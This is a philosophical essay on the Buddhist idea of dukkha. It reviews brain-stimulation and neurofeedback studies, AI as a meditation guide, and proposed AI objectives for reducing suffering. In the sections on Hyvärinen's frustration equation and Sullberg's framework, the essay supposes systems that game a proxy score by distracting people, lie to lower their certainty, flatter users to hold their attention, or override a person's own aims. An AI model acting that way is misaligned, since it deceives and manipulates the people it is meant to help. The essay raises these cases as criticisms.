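The noble eightfold path, the remedy for all three forms of dukkha, consists of things a person does and ways a person thinks. In the Pali Text Society's *Dukkha Suttaṃ*, Sāriputta lists its parts as right view, aim, speech, action, living, effort, mindfulness and concentration. Nobody else can make right effort for a person, although an infusion pump can give that person morphine while they sleep.

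### The Buddha as a guide

Verse 165 of the *Dhammapada*, a popular collection of the Buddha's sayings, states this view most bluntly. In Access to Insight's *Attavagga* it reads, "Purity and impurity depend on oneself; no one can purify another." According to a note in IntraText's *Dhammapada*, the last phrase in Pali means both that nobody purifies another person and that no other person purifies oneself. The verse therefore limits what a helper can do and what a sufferer can expect from others.

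The verses around verse 165 are about conduct. One warns that the evil people do grinds them down as a diamond grinds a gem. Verse 165 is therefore mainly about responsibility for one's own actions, and reading it as a claim about ignorance stretches it a little. The same chapter advises teachers to practise what they teach before they instruct others, which suggests that instruction can help.

Verse 276 describes the help that is possible. People must strive for themselves, and "the Buddhas only point the way" (Access to Insight's *Maggavagga*).

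The Buddha explains what this means in MN 107, a conversation with Gaṇaka Moggallāna, a brahmin who taught accountancy. In Access to Insight's *Ganakamoggallana Sutta*, the brahmin says that accountants start a pupil on "one one, two twos" and work up to a hundred, and asks whether the Buddha has a similar course. The Buddha describes one in which a monk first learns to keep the rules, then to guard his senses, eat moderately, stay wakeful and pay attention to everyday movements. The monk then finds a quiet place, clears his mind of five hindrances, such as ill will and doubt, and enters four stages of deep meditation.

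The brahmin asks whether everyone who gets this instruction reaches nirvana. The Buddha admits that some don't, and the brahmin asks why, since the goal, the path and the teacher all exist. The Buddha asks him to imagine giving two men the same directions to the city of Rājagaha. One arrives safely, and the other takes a wrong road and heads west. The brahmin protests that he can't do anything about that because he only shows the way, and the Buddha says the same is true of himself.

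The teacher admits that some of his own students fail, though he could hardly be better qualified. But the comparison assumes that every traveller has to walk. It doesn't explain why nobody could pick up the man who is heading west and drive him to Rājagaha in a cart.

### Merit and the power of others

Many Buddhists believe something like the cart exists. The most widespread form of this belief concerns merit, the good that comes to people from their good deeds. In Theravāda countries, families share merit with dead relatives. The usual explanation is that the dead benefit by rejoicing in the good deed, so they still do something for themselves. Mahāyāna Buddhists go further and dedicate their merit to the awakening of all beings.

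Merit is supposed to improve people's circumstances, for example through a better rebirth or a chance to hear the teaching. Better circumstances could remove a great deal of pain and put someone in a good position to practise, but they would not by themselves correct the person's ignorance.

Pure Land Buddhists rely on the Buddha Amitābha (Amida in Japanese), who vowed that people who sincerely trust him and call on him would be born in his pure land. They often quote a treatise attributed to Nāgārjuna that compares the hard path to a journey on foot and the easy path to a voyage by boat. In most accounts, though, people still have to complete the path after they arrive. The pure land makes this much easier, because its residents have a Buddha to teach them, face no hardship and cannot fall back into a worse life.

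Shinran (1173–1263), who founded the largest Pure Land school in Japan, left people much less to do. He thought their efforts to save themselves were too full of self-regard to succeed, so even their trust in Amida had to be a gift from Amida. He also taught that birth in the pure land is itself awakening. Japanese Buddhists call Amida's help "other-power" and a person's own efforts "self-power".

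Shinran's view is hard to reconcile with verse 165, and it shows that Buddhists don't all agree that people must purify themselves. But it gives little support to the idea that a machine could do it for them. Shinran holds that Amida can help because he is a Buddha who fulfilled his vows over immense periods of time, and an engineer has nothing comparable to offer. Shinran would presumably also see an attempt to engineer awakening as a form of self-power.

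Other Mahāyāna teachers are closer to the early texts. Tibetans often quote a verse according to which Buddhas free people by teaching them how things are, not by washing away misdeeds with water, removing suffering with their hands or transplanting their own realisation into others. The argument is that Buddhas have unlimited compassion, so they would already have removed everyone's ignorance directly if they could, yet people are still ignorant.

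### The argument from insight

The argument that no one else can directly end a person's conditioned suffering has three steps. The first is that conditioned suffering depends on ignorance. *AI as a Buddhist Self-Overcoming Technique in Another Medium* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes a passage in which Vasubandhu argues that the defilements arise from clinging to a self, and that liberation is impossible while this clinging continues. This step assumes that conditioned suffering consists of dormant tendencies rather than the rise and fall of conditioned things, which even awakening would not end.

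The second step is that only insight ends ignorance. Verses 277 to 279 of the *Dhammapada* describe people who see "with wisdom" that conditioned things are impermanent and unsatisfactory and that nothing is a self, and who then turn away from suffering. Insight has to change how a person reacts, so agreeing with these statements is not enough. Krašovec points out that better theories of the mind don't change desire and attachment, much as smokers can know the statistics on lung cancer and still want a cigarette.

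The third step is that nobody can have an insight for someone else. When a teacher sees through the idea of a lasting self, the student's craving does not change. The conclusion is that nobody can end another person's conditioned suffering.

The third step is true, but the three steps show only that insight has to occur in the sufferer. Someone else might still be able to cause it, just as one person can't sneeze for another but can make them sneeze with pepper.

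Buddhists hold that everything except nirvana depends on causes. That includes insight, and many of its causes already come from outside the person. In SN 45.2, the Buddha tells Ānanda that good friends are "the whole of the spiritual life", since a monk who has them will develop the eightfold path (*SN 45 Magga Saṃyutta*). Zen teachers use riddles to jolt students out of their usual ways of thinking. If a friend's advice or a riddle can help cause insight, a drug or a pulse of ultrasound might too.

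The doctrine of non-self strengthens the objection. A person's own effort also has causes, such as good health, an encouraging parent or a fright, and Buddhists deny that there is an inner owner who adds something of its own. This counts against the reply that effort is different in kind from these outside causes. "By oneself", in verse 165, can then only mean "by processes in this body and mind", which a device could in principle start.

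MN 107 gives a partial answer, since good outside conditions were not enough for the man who went west. The Buddha supplied mostly words, and the man needed something more, but the example doesn't show that nobody could ever supply it.

### Suppressing and uprooting

A better answer depends on the difference between suppressing an affliction and uprooting it. Buddhaghosa compares suppression to pressing down waterweed with a pot. The weed is still alive and comes back up when someone lifts the pot. He compares uprooting to a thunderbolt striking a tree, which never grows again. Concentration suppresses the hindrances, while the insight of someone on the path uproots the afflictions.

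The Buddha makes a similar distinction near the end of his talk with the accountant. Although the course he has just described ends in a meditation with "neither anguish nor joy", he says it is his instruction for learners, who have not yet reached perfection. The same practices are a pleasant way to live for the perfected ones, who have destroyed the "cankers", the deepest defilements.

Suppose a man has been angry with his sister for years. During a week of deep meditation he doesn't feel the anger, and a sedative might have the same effect. In both cases the anger is likely to return when she telephones. If he had uprooted it, she could repeat the remark that started the quarrel and he would not get angry, even without the sedative.

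The claim implies that outside systems can only suppress a person's conditioned suffering, not end it. This is plausible for anything that works by calming people, but less clearly true of every possible device, as two imaginary examples show.

The first device destroys the brain's capacity for anger. The man's anger never comes back, which resembles uprooting it, but he still takes himself to be a lasting self with a reputation to defend. That mistake could produce envy or greed instead, so Buddhists can reasonably say that he has lost only one symptom of ignorance.

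The second device makes him see that what he was defending doesn't exist in the way he thought. He can explain this, test it against his own experience and apply it to the next quarrel. If such a device were possible, the distinction between suppressing and uprooting would give no reason to reject it, because he would have had the insight himself. The argument rules out replacing insight with something else, but not causing insight from outside.

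Nobody has built the second device, and it isn't obvious how anyone would. The distinction does suggest that we can judge existing devices by switching them off and waiting to see what suffering returns.

### Devices that aim at equanimity

Most of the research concerns the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. It belongs to the default mode network, a group of regions that seem to be involved in mind-wandering and thinking about oneself. Some researchers link activity in the posterior cingulate to getting "caught up in" an experience. Equanimity is roughly the opposite, the ability to let experiences come and go without grasping or resisting them. A device that produced equanimity would act close to the step where feeling leads to craving.

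Focused ultrasound can reach the region without surgery by sending pulses of sound through the skull. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network*, Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 healthy people, averaging about 20 years old, to real or sham ultrasound. The real treatment took five minutes, in bursts of 30 seconds. For the sham, a researcher held an unplugged device against the person's head.

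Connections within the default mode network weakened after real ultrasound but not after the sham. However, the difference between the two groups, which is the relevant test of the ultrasound's effect, was not significant. Mindfulness scores rose in both groups, also with no significant difference between them.

The evidence about the self is slightly better. On a 21-item questionnaire, people who had received real ultrasound agreed more strongly than the sham group with "I lost all sense of ego", and with two items about distorted time and seeing past events. With 21 items, one such difference would be likely by chance. Eleven of the 15 people who received real ultrasound guessed that their treatment was real, compared with three in the sham group. Either they felt something or their guesses influenced their answers. *All the latest human tFUS studies*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls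 the effects "subtle and game-able". About an hour after the ultrasound, everyone reported being back to normal.

Later studies tested people while they meditated. In *Facilitating Meditation with Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation*, ten experienced meditators received ultrasound to one of three brain regions, or a sham, in separate sessions. They reported deeper meditation when the ultrasound targeted the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, but not when it targeted the posterior cingulate cortex. The result raises doubts about whether most of the field has chosen the right target, though ten people are too few to settle the question.

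*Enhancing Meditative Development with Transcranial Focused Ultrasound* (Ehmann, Lord and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day silent retreat where 28 meditators each had two ultrasound sessions. They reported more equanimity, concentration and clarity on the days with ultrasound, and some had strong emotional releases. Their mindfulness scores also rose over the retreat, but ten days of silent meditation could have caused that alone. The study had no randomised sham group and no long-term follow-up.

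*Facilitating Mindfulness Training with Ultrasonic Neuromodulation* (Lord, Lord and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ultrasound as part of a training. In the trial, 24 people who had never meditated enrolled in a two-week mindfulness course. Real ultrasound made activity in the default mode network more separate from that in the central executive network, which helps to control attention. People with more of this separation reported more acceptance and chose to meditate for longer. This is a correlation in a small sample, so it doesn't show that the brain change caused either benefit.

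The extra practice is the most interesting result from a Buddhist point of view. If it holds up, ultrasound would be helping people to train, as a painkiller can, without replacing the training. Lord described this aim to the science writer Lucy Tu, comparing brain stimulation to "training wheels for the mind". His colleague Jay Sanguinetti tried it on himself for four weeks of a 15-week online retreat, and told Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, that he noticed an extreme quiet within the first week. Suppression would also produce quiet during the weeks of stimulation, so we would need to know how he was after it ended to tell whether it had helped him train.

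Neurofeedback requires more of the person. A scanner or electrodes measure brain activity, a screen displays it, and the meditator tries to change it. *Neurofeedback Training Facilitates Awareness and Enhances Emotional Well-being Associated with Real-World Meditation* (Ganesan, Van Dam and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 40 beginners trained for two days in a powerful scanner. Half saw a score based on activity in their own posterior cingulate cortex, and the other half unknowingly saw someone else's score. All of them then meditated at home for a week, in four sessions of five minutes.

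Emotional distress fell by 4.8 points in the group with real feedback and by 1.6 in the other group. Awareness of thoughts during meditation also held up better after real feedback. But both groups quieted the target region equally well, and the group with real feedback got worse at counting breaths, a common test of attention. The researchers suggest that the benefit came from a change in how the target region interacts with a frontal region that controls attention. That may be right, but they had not registered their predictions in advance, and they followed participants for only a week.

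*Posterior cingulate cortex downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in adolescents* reports a similar result from a randomised trial in adolescents who had experienced early adversity. Real and sham feedback quietened the region to the same extent. One likely explanation is that trying to control a signal takes concentration, whether or not the signal comes from one's own brain.

*Meditation and neurofeedback* (Tal, Yang and Sacchet, 2026) reviewed 30 such studies, with 837 participants in all. Beginners could usually change the target activity while they watched the display, but they generally didn't sustain the change when they meditated without it. Researchers had followed up only five of the 25 separate groups of participants, for between one week and three months. Only six of the 30 studies included people who meditated without feedback.

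Researchers also disagree about what a trained brain looks like. Lord and colleagues treat separation between the two networks as typical of long-term meditators. Ganesan and colleagues report that the posterior cingulate cortex usually works more closely with the frontal region in studies of meditators at rest. Both could be right if the pattern changes between rest and meditation. Until researchers resolve this, a device can't simply steer a beginner's brain towards an expert's.

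None of these studies tested for dormant tendencies, for example by provoking people months after the last session. The devices may well calm some people and help some of them to practise, but there is no evidence yet that they uproot these tendencies.

### AI as a teacher

Teaching avoids most of these problems, because the student reaches the insight and the teacher only helps. Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, a Tibetan monk, describes three levels of Buddhist study in *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (Sangpo and Green, 2026). Students first become well informed, then question what they have learned until they are convinced of it, and finally work it into their daily lives.

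A chatbot can help with the first level, and it could help with the second by answering objections at any hour and raising new ones. Sangpo's doubts concern the third. He compares relying on AI for inner growth to sending a robot to the gym, where it lifts the weights and gets an impressive score while its owner's muscles waste away.

The comparison is a good argument against an AI that does the exercise for someone, but not against one that acts as a trainer, which is how the Buddha describes himself to the accountant. Sangpo also became more hopeful about AI after hearing of small systems that help communities build healthy relationships.

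Sangpo has a second worry, which also applies to trainers. A compassionate person sometimes does something unpleasant for a long-term benefit. Sangpo suspects that AI would always be kind and relieve any immediate distress, so people would never face the difficulties they learn from. A meditation guide that reassured students whenever they became restless could have this fault.

In *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, Travagnin (2026) asks what kind of help AI offers. *Upāya*, or skilful means, is a method for reaching a goal. A *kalyāṇamitra*, or spiritual friend, is a companion who guides a person towards awakening. The Buddha tells Ānanda that spiritual friendship is the whole of the spiritual life, and AI can provide this if it can be a spiritual friend. If it is only a skilful means, it is a tool like a book or a bell.

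A Buddhist temple in China developed the robot monk Xian'er to attract visitors and make Buddhism more appealing to modern people, which makes it a skilful means. Several young Buddhists have also talked and practised with it online, and Travagnin thinks it has become something of a spiritual friend to them. People can evidently use a machine in ways its makers didn't have in mind. That doesn't mean Xian'er is a good spiritual friend, and Travagnin's account includes no measure of how these young people changed.

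Travagnin mentions two arguments that AI can be a spiritual friend. Masahiro Mori, a Japanese roboticist, holds that everything, including AI, has Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. But the same reasoning would imply that any object can be a spiritual friend, which is implausible. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that robots could replace people in spiritual roles if people imagine them as free of human failings. That might explain why someone would trust a robot, but it doesn't show that the trust is deserved.

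Krašovec offers a stronger version of this idea. He argues that AI has no living body and so has none of the desire and attachment that come with one. It might therefore achieve what human intelligence is badly suited to achieve, and overcome the human altogether. Even if he is right, a machine's lack of craving does not reduce a person's. At most, the machine would have one qualification of a good teacher, which is not wanting money or admiration from its students, though the company that runs it might want both.

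The *Dhammapada* sets a higher standard by asking teachers to practice what they teach. A chatbot has never sat through a painful hour of meditation or given up something it wanted. A Buddhist teacher writing in *Tricycle* considers whether developers could build a Buddhist ethic of virtue into AI, and concludes, "Frankly, I think not." Someone defending the chatbot might reply that directions to Rājagaha can be accurate even if the person who wrote them has never been there.

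Accuracy is a problem too. The forum of SuttaCentral, a website that publishes early Buddhist texts, has a numbered series of at least 16 discussions about AI. The first is a call to keep the site free of AI forever. Another describes machine translations of the discourses as "the wrong solution for the wrong problem", and a third is titled "What's good in AI is taken from humans". A separate thread about a monk who now uses AI suggests that monastics disagree. The complaint about translation is serious because a student who faithfully follows mistranslated instructions will still go the wrong way.

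An AI guide that talks to a student every day might notice a wrong turn sooner than the Buddha of MN 107, who sends the traveller off and hears later that he got lost. The Buddha's course also depends on this kind of attention, since he gives each new instruction only when the monk is ready for it. But the AI would have to judge readiness mostly from what students say about themselves, which can be wrong. A human teacher has the same difficulty, though one who lives in the same monastery can also see how the student treats other people.

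Nobody seems to have published a trial testing whether a Buddhist chatbot weakens craving or ignorance. The trials of therapy chatbots measured symptoms such as anxiety and low mood. Tal and colleagues likewise found no neurofeedback study that compared the method with a human teacher or included live instruction from one. They consider this a serious omission because beginners often need help with what comes up in meditation, and feedback could make those experiences more intense.

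A useful trial would randomly assign beginners to an AI guide, a human teacher or a book of instructions, and follow them for at least a year. Keeping them in the trial would be difficult, since Tal and colleagues report that fewer than 55% of people who use meditation apps continue after the first month. The researchers would then withdraw the AI guide for some months before testing how students reacted to insults, disappointments and bad news. If the students had been calmer only while they could ask the chatbot for help, it would have worked more like the pot, which holds waterweed down only while it sits there, than like a teacher.

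## What existing AI proposals would measure and reduce

Before running such a trial, researchers would have to decide what kind of suffering the AI guide should reduce and how to measure it. Several writers who bring Buddhist ideas into AI have proposed definitions of suffering that a system could use, ranging from an ethical rule in plain language to an equation. These definitions differ in how much of dukkha they cover.

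### Less suffering for everyone

Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok, proposes the broadest rule. In *What Buddhism can do for AI ethics* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2021), he argues that any ethical use of AI must try to decrease pain and suffering for everyone, not only for the people who use it. Under this rule, nobody should use facial recognition unless they can show that it reduces suffering or promotes well-being. Where the effects are unclear, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the technology.

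"For everyone" includes the people a system harms as well as those it helps. A face scanner at a border might save ten thousand travellers five minutes each, but also lead guards to detain one innocent woman for a week. A company that surveyed only its satisfied customers would miss the harm to her.

Hongladarom starts from the premise that all sentient beings want to avoid pain, so his rule applies most directly to painful suffering. He also allows a broad reading, on which reducing suffering includes fixing any unsatisfactory system or process, but a confusing benefits form is unsatisfactory in a much more ordinary sense than the five aggregates are. In practice, the burden of proof is also easier to meet for felt pain, because a company can collect pain scores but would struggle to prove that its product had weakened anyone's dormant tendencies.

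The article comes closest to the deeper forms of dukkha when it discusses the people who build AI. Hongladarom thinks they should keep training themselves towards the complete end of suffering. A programmer who craved status less might well design a less manipulative companion app. That app would encourage less craving in its users, but they would still have to do their own training.

### Stress as a gap

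*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) connects dukkha with stress in living things. *Engineering Compassion*, a guest article for the Buddhism and AI Initiative in which Sullberg gives his own views, builds on this idea. In this framework, stress is the gap between how things are and how an agent wants them to be, care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the ability to find ways of relieving it. An agent's goals can be very simple. A bacterium following a trail of sugar has a goal, and so does a person trying to buy a house.

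Sullberg hopes to model compassion as concern for the stress of others. He draws on active inference, which describes any thinking system as working to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it encounters. The system can do this by changing the world or by changing its expectations. For example, a man who lives above a noisy bar can persuade the owner to close earlier, or he can stop needing quiet. Engineers usually work on the first kind of solution, while Buddhists have more to say about the second, so this definition of stress connects with the second noble truth.

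But a prisoner who has given up hope of release also has a smaller gap. If a system's only goal were to shrink the gap, crushing the prisoner's hopes would count as much as freeing him.

The definition handles painful suffering fairly well. Someone with a toothache wants it to stop, and the gap closes when it does. The Buddha's splinter is a harder case, because he felt the pain without craving its end. If only conscious wants count as goals, the splinter caused him no stress. If the body's tendency to repair itself also counts, as the bacterium example suggests it should, the wound caused stress whether or not he minded it. Counting that tendency is safer for patients, since a calm meditator with a broken hip still needs treatment.

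The suffering of change is harder to address. The leper in the *Māgandiya Sutta* wants to scorch his sores, and a pit of hot charcoal closes the gap between what he wants and what he has. Sullberg writes that beings often reach their goals and find them unsatisfactory, or pursue the wrong goals entirely, and he warns about AI that flatters users to hold their attention. He therefore requires a compassionate system to recognise what people need. That should stop it from handing the leper more charcoal, but the system can't work out what he needs from the size of the gap. It would need a separate theory of which goals harm the people who have them.

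A theory of that kind also revives critics' worry that AI designed to help people flourish will push them towards someone else's idea of a good life. Sullberg replies that compassion responds to suffering and imposes no fixed idea of the good. This reply works for a toothache, but less well when a system classifies a contented person's goal as craving, because that judgement depends on a view about how people should live.

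Conditioned suffering hardly appears in the gap. Neither the woman at her desk nor the gods in their painless heavens want anything to be different. Sullberg does say that all beings eventually fail at their most basic goal, staying alive. On that reading, even the woman has a gap between her wish to live and the fact that she will die. But a system could narrow it only by prolonging her life, which would not weaken her craving for life.

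### Hyvärinen's frustration equation

Hyvärinen, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, has developed the most detailed of these accounts. *Summary of “Painful Intelligence”* (2024) treats human suffering as an error signal, similar to the signals that AI systems learn from. When people get less reward than they expected, the brain registers the difference as unpleasant. "Reward" here means anything the learning system counts as good, such as food, praise or a visit from a friend. The signal is useful because it improves the next prediction.

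In *Defining suffering*, a chapter of the book, Hyvärinen uses "suffering" to mean mental pain and excludes physical pain, though painful suffering includes both. His theory therefore fits the second dart much better than the first.

It starts with reward loss, which *Frustration due to reward prediction error* defines as expected reward minus obtained reward. If people get more than they expected, the loss is zero. Expected reward takes probability into account, so a 50% chance of ten pieces of chocolate counts as five pieces. In a later chapter, *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, Hyvärinen multiplies the loss by three other terms. In shortened form, his equation is:

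**frustration = perceived reward loss × certainty × attention × (simulations + 1)**

His own wording for the four terms is as follows.

- Perceived reward loss is the "perception of (the difference of expected and obtained reward)". Hyvärinen includes perception because a shortfall that nobody notices can't hurt.
- Certainty is the "level of certainty attributed to that perception". It runs from zero, for complete uncertainty, to one.
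- Attention is the "amount of attention paid to it". This term also covers how seriously the person takes what is in their mind.
- The last term is the "number of times it is simulated, plus one for the initial perception". A simulation is a replay of the event in memory, or a rehearsal of it in advance.

Suppose a father thinks there is an 80% chance that his daughter will visit on Sunday, and a visit is worth 10 units of reward to him. His expected reward is 8. She phones briefly instead, which is worth 2, so the loss is 6. He is fairly sure he has missed something good (0.9), gives the disappointment half his attention (0.5), and replays the call three times that evening, so he experiences the disappointment four times. His frustration is 6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 4, or 10.8.

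An AI system could halve that figure to 5.4 in several ways. It could help his daughter find time for a longer call worth 5 units, which would cut the loss to 3. It could warn him that the chance of a visit was only 50%, which would lower his expected reward to 5 and also cut the loss to 3. It could halve his attention by putting on a film, or interrupt his brooding so that he replays the call once instead of three times. It could even halve his certainty by persuading him that he can't know whether a visit would have gone well.

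All five measures give the same result, although only the first gives him more time with his daughter. A system designed to minimise frustration with the least effort would probably choose the film. The numbers are invented, and Hyvärinen doesn't claim that anyone could necessarily quantify suffering. He wants to show how the quantities are related so that people can see where to intervene.

### Which terms an outside system could change

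An outside system can change the obtained reward most directly, by supplying what someone wants. Hyvärinen's *Reprogramming the brain to reduce suffering* treats this as the conventional approach and largely sets it aside. Many good things are scarce, and people come to expect whatever they regularly get. If the father gets a long call every Sunday, his expected reward rises to 5, and a short call that once pleased him becomes a loss of 3.

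An AI system can partly influence how much reward a person expects by giving an honest forecast, or at least by not raising false hopes. But much of the brain's forecasting is unconscious, so hearing a lower probability doesn't reliably lower the expectation. Hyvärinen recommends that people learn to recognise how little they control, and he treats meditation as a way of retraining the brain by giving it many direct observations of things changing. The meditator has to make these observations personally, though an app can schedule the sessions.

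Low expectations do not always indicate progress, since a severely depressed man who expects nothing good also has very little reward loss. *Reprogramming the brain to reduce suffering* notes that people usually find uncertainty and lack of control stressful, yet Buddhist practice, which draws attention to both, tends to reduce stress. Hyvärinen suspects that acceptance explains this. The equation has no separate term for acceptance, so a system that used it as a score could misclassify despair as equanimity.

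Rewarding an AI system for lowering people's certainty raises an ethical problem, because the system could lie and make them doubt real losses. A friend can lower certainty truthfully, by pointing out that an apparent setback may turn out well. Hyvärinen instead has in mind a general recognition that all perception involves guesswork, which he links to the Mahāyāna idea of emptiness. Like any insight, this recognition has to occur in the person who is suffering.

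Attention is the easiest term for a machine to change and the hardest to interpret. Distraction lowers it, while the Buddha's advice to the sick monks to watch each feeling raises it. For simplicity, Hyvärinen uses the term for both how much people notice a loss and how seriously they take it. In meditation these can move in opposite directions, since a monk may observe a disappointment in great detail and hardly take it personally. If the term covered only noticing, the equation would seem to imply that the monks should suffer more when they follow the advice. A system that estimated attention from eye movements or screen time would detect only the noticing.

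Simulations are a more promising target. A therapy program can teach people to catch themselves brooding, and neurofeedback has a similar aim. Some replaying is useful, though. Hyvärinen explains that brains learn in small steps and so need to go over an event many times. A father who never thought about a missed visit again might not notice that he had been pushing his daughter away.

### Whether anything in the theory matches conditioned suffering

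*Reprogramming the brain to reduce suffering* translates the three marks of existence into AI terms, with impermanence as uncertainty, non-self as uncontrollability, and dukkha as unsatisfactoriness. Uncertainty and uncontrollability resemble what Harris calls the object-related drawbacks of pleasure. Unsatisfactoriness is closer to the subject-related drawbacks, because it consists mainly of insatiability, the tendency of a reward-seeking agent to want more however much it gets. It also includes "evolutionary obsessions", such as cravings for sugar and status that people might reject on reflection.

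Hyvärinen admits that unsatisfactoriness works "a bit outside of the frustration equation". His example is chocolate that is easy to get and always tastes good. Eating it causes no reward loss, so the equation gives a frustration of zero. Over time, though, the eater comes to expect more and may become ill. The example describes the suffering of change well, and it shows that the four terms cover even this form only partly.

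The match with conditioned suffering is even weaker. The woman at her desk gets only what she expects from the feel of her sleeves, which is nothing special, so her reward loss and frustration are both zero. The closest thing to conditioned suffering in Hyvärinen's theory is the condition of the agent the equation applies to. She has limited knowledge and ability to calculate, lives in a very complicated world, and has evolved to keep pursuing rewards she didn't choose. All of this is true even while she reads contentedly, just as Tsongkhapa's boil is there when nothing touches it.

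Awakening would not remove all of a person's limits. An awakened person still can't predict the weather, for example. *Overview of the causes and mechanisms* separates these limits from what Hyvärinen calls "meta-ignorance", people's failure to recognise the limits. This includes not knowing that their goals are arbitrary, that their concepts are fuzzy, or that they have little control over their own minds. People can correct this ignorance, unlike the limits themselves. It is also much closer to the ignorance that Vasubandhu and Tsongkhapa describe. The equation has no term for meta-ignorance, although meta-ignorance affects several of its terms.

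A system might find indirect evidence of insatiability. If it had recorded someone's hopes and disappointments for ten years, it could estimate how quickly their expectations rose after each success. A slower rise would suggest that they had become less insatiable, but it could also mean that they were getting older or more tired.

In *Summarizing the mechanisms of suffering*, Hyvärinen suggests that desire may itself be a kind of suffering, even before anything goes wrong. The brain may treat every desire as a threat because it might go unfulfilled, or it may register the difference between the goal and the present situation as an error. The second possibility is almost the same as Sullberg's gap. Hyvärinen leaves the question to future research.

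The other idea is that almost any failed prediction may be slightly unpleasant, even when no reward is at stake. This could apply to the woman at her desk, whose brain constantly makes small wrong predictions. But conditioned suffering would then be a stream of tiny pains that she doesn't notice, and Mipham's objection would apply again.

### Boundless care and the AILuminate test

Hyvärinen says his book leaves out almost everything about social life, and that later Buddhists criticised early Buddhism for a similar omission. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025; also known as *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*) puts concern for others at the centre. It proposes that developers build AI around four principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (seeing no hard line between oneself and others) and boundless care for all beings.

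In Laukkonen and colleagues' mathematical sketch of boundless care, the system treats other people's distress much as it treats its own errors. They propose setting a high precision, which controls how strongly the system responds to a signal, for signs of distress. The system would then take more people's pain into account, but it would still miss suffering that produces no distress signal, such as a contented leper's. They want care to work over long periods, and they note that some suffering is necessary for a later good, as in raising a child. They also warn against compassion without insight into the causes of distress, but their formula doesn't specify how the system would acquire that insight.

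In one test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 100 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with and without four principles added to its instructions. Without them, its replies averaged 59.4 out of 100 for safety. Adding boundless care, one of the principles, raised the average to 71.6, and adding all four raised it to 74.7. When a student asked for help with cheating, GPT-4o gave a one-line refusal without the principles. With boundless care added, it sympathised with the student's stress and suggested ways to use the remaining hours.

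GPT-4o also graded the replies, and 40% of each score depended on wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance. A model that had just been told to show compassion would naturally do well on empathetic tone. More importantly for dukkha, the test measured only the text of the replies. No student received the advice, and nobody checked whether anyone felt less distress afterwards, coped better with loss, or craved less.

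### Problems and predicaments

Each of these proposals gives a system something to reduce. Peter Hershock, an American philosopher who writes on Buddhism and technology, questions whether suffering can always be treated that way. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), he distinguishes problems from predicaments. People have a problem when they know what they want but their current methods no longer achieve it, and a better method solves it. They have a predicament when their own values or aims conflict, so that no method can satisfy them all. Hershock says people have to resolve a predicament, rather than solve it, by becoming clearer about what matters to them and committing to it.

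Most painful suffering is a problem in this sense. A patient with a kidney stone, the doctor and the family all want the pain to stop, and all would prefer a more effective drug. It becomes a predicament when relief requires giving up something else the patient values. A dying woman may want to be free of pain and also awake when her son arrives, but the only dose that stops the pain may put her to sleep. An AI system could calculate the doses and predict the hours of wakefulness far better than a tired doctor, but it couldn't work out from those figures how much she values an hour with her son.

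Part of the suffering of change is a technical problem, which solutions like sea walls and backup copies can address. But the owner of the house on the cliff also wants to love that particular house without being hurt when it goes, and no sea wall removes that conflict. The Replika users had a similar conflict if they wanted a companion that kept improving but never changed.

Hershock adds a reason to expect technical solutions to make this worse. He argues that as people get better at getting what they want, they also get better at wanting, because each success strengthens the habit of looking for the next thing. This is close to Hyvärinen's insatiability, but Hyvärinen mainly describes ways for individuals to retrain their own minds, while Hershock also wants societies to ask which wants their technologies should serve.

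Conditioned suffering looks like a predicament because most people value the things Buddhists tell them to stop craving. A young pianist may want peace of mind but also badly want to win a competition. A Buddhist could object that these values don't truly conflict, because the pianist is mistaken about what winning can provide and the conflict will disappear when she sees that. But she doesn't see it yet, and a system that treated her ambition as an error to correct would be deciding the question for her.

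Once a nun has committed herself to ending craving, she has resolved the predicament for herself, and some of her remaining difficulties are problems in Hershock's sense. She may need a better translation, a cure for the back pain that interrupts her sitting, or an honest record of how often she lost her temper this month. An AI system could help with all of these without having to decide whether she should want to be free.

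## Whether reducing felt pain misses what Buddhists mean by suffering

Hyvärinen's equation gives a contented person a frustration score of zero, and a goal that counted only felt pain would do the same. Critics can call this a serious gap, but zero may be the right score for someone who isn't suffering. Both sides can find support in Buddhist philosophy. Applying a definite formula to a few cases makes it easier to see where they disagree.

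### Three lives and a formula

Let *v* stand for how a person feels at a given moment, from −10 for the worst pain to +10 for the greatest pleasure, with 0 for a neutral feeling. A felt-pain objective tells a system to make this total as small as possible:

**felt pain = the sum over time of max(0, −v)**

The expression max(0, −v) means "zero or minus v, whichever is larger". A moment at −4 adds 4 to the total, while a moment at 0 or +6 adds nothing, so pleasure does not affect the total.

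This example uses three invented people, each with one feeling per day to keep the sums simple. A gardener has chronic back pain and feels −4 every day. A teacher is happily married and feels +6 every day for 30 days, until his wife dies. He then feels −7 for 60 days, −3 for the next 100 days, and +1 after that. A librarian is calm and feels 0 every day.

| | Felt pain after 30 days | Felt pain after a year |
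|---|---|---|
| Gardener (chronic pain) | 120 | 1,460 |
| Teacher (about to lose his wife) | 0 | 720 |
| Librarian (calm and neutral) | 0 | 0 |

The formula measures the gardener's pain immediately. It gives the teacher a perfect score on the day before his wife dies and includes his grief only over the longer period. Even then, it counts only the painful days. If he had dropped from +6 to 0 and stayed there, he would still have scored zero despite losing everything he enjoyed.

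The system never flags the librarian, however long it watches her. It would give her the same score if she were awakened or if she were full of dormant anger that nothing had provoked that year.

### The case that the formula misses the point

Breyer (2015) argues in *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology* that, at least in the Pali tradition, the cessation of suffering is the only thing good in itself. He calls this the Nirodha View, after the Pali word for cessation. The view seems at first to fit the formula, which also assigns no value to pleasure.

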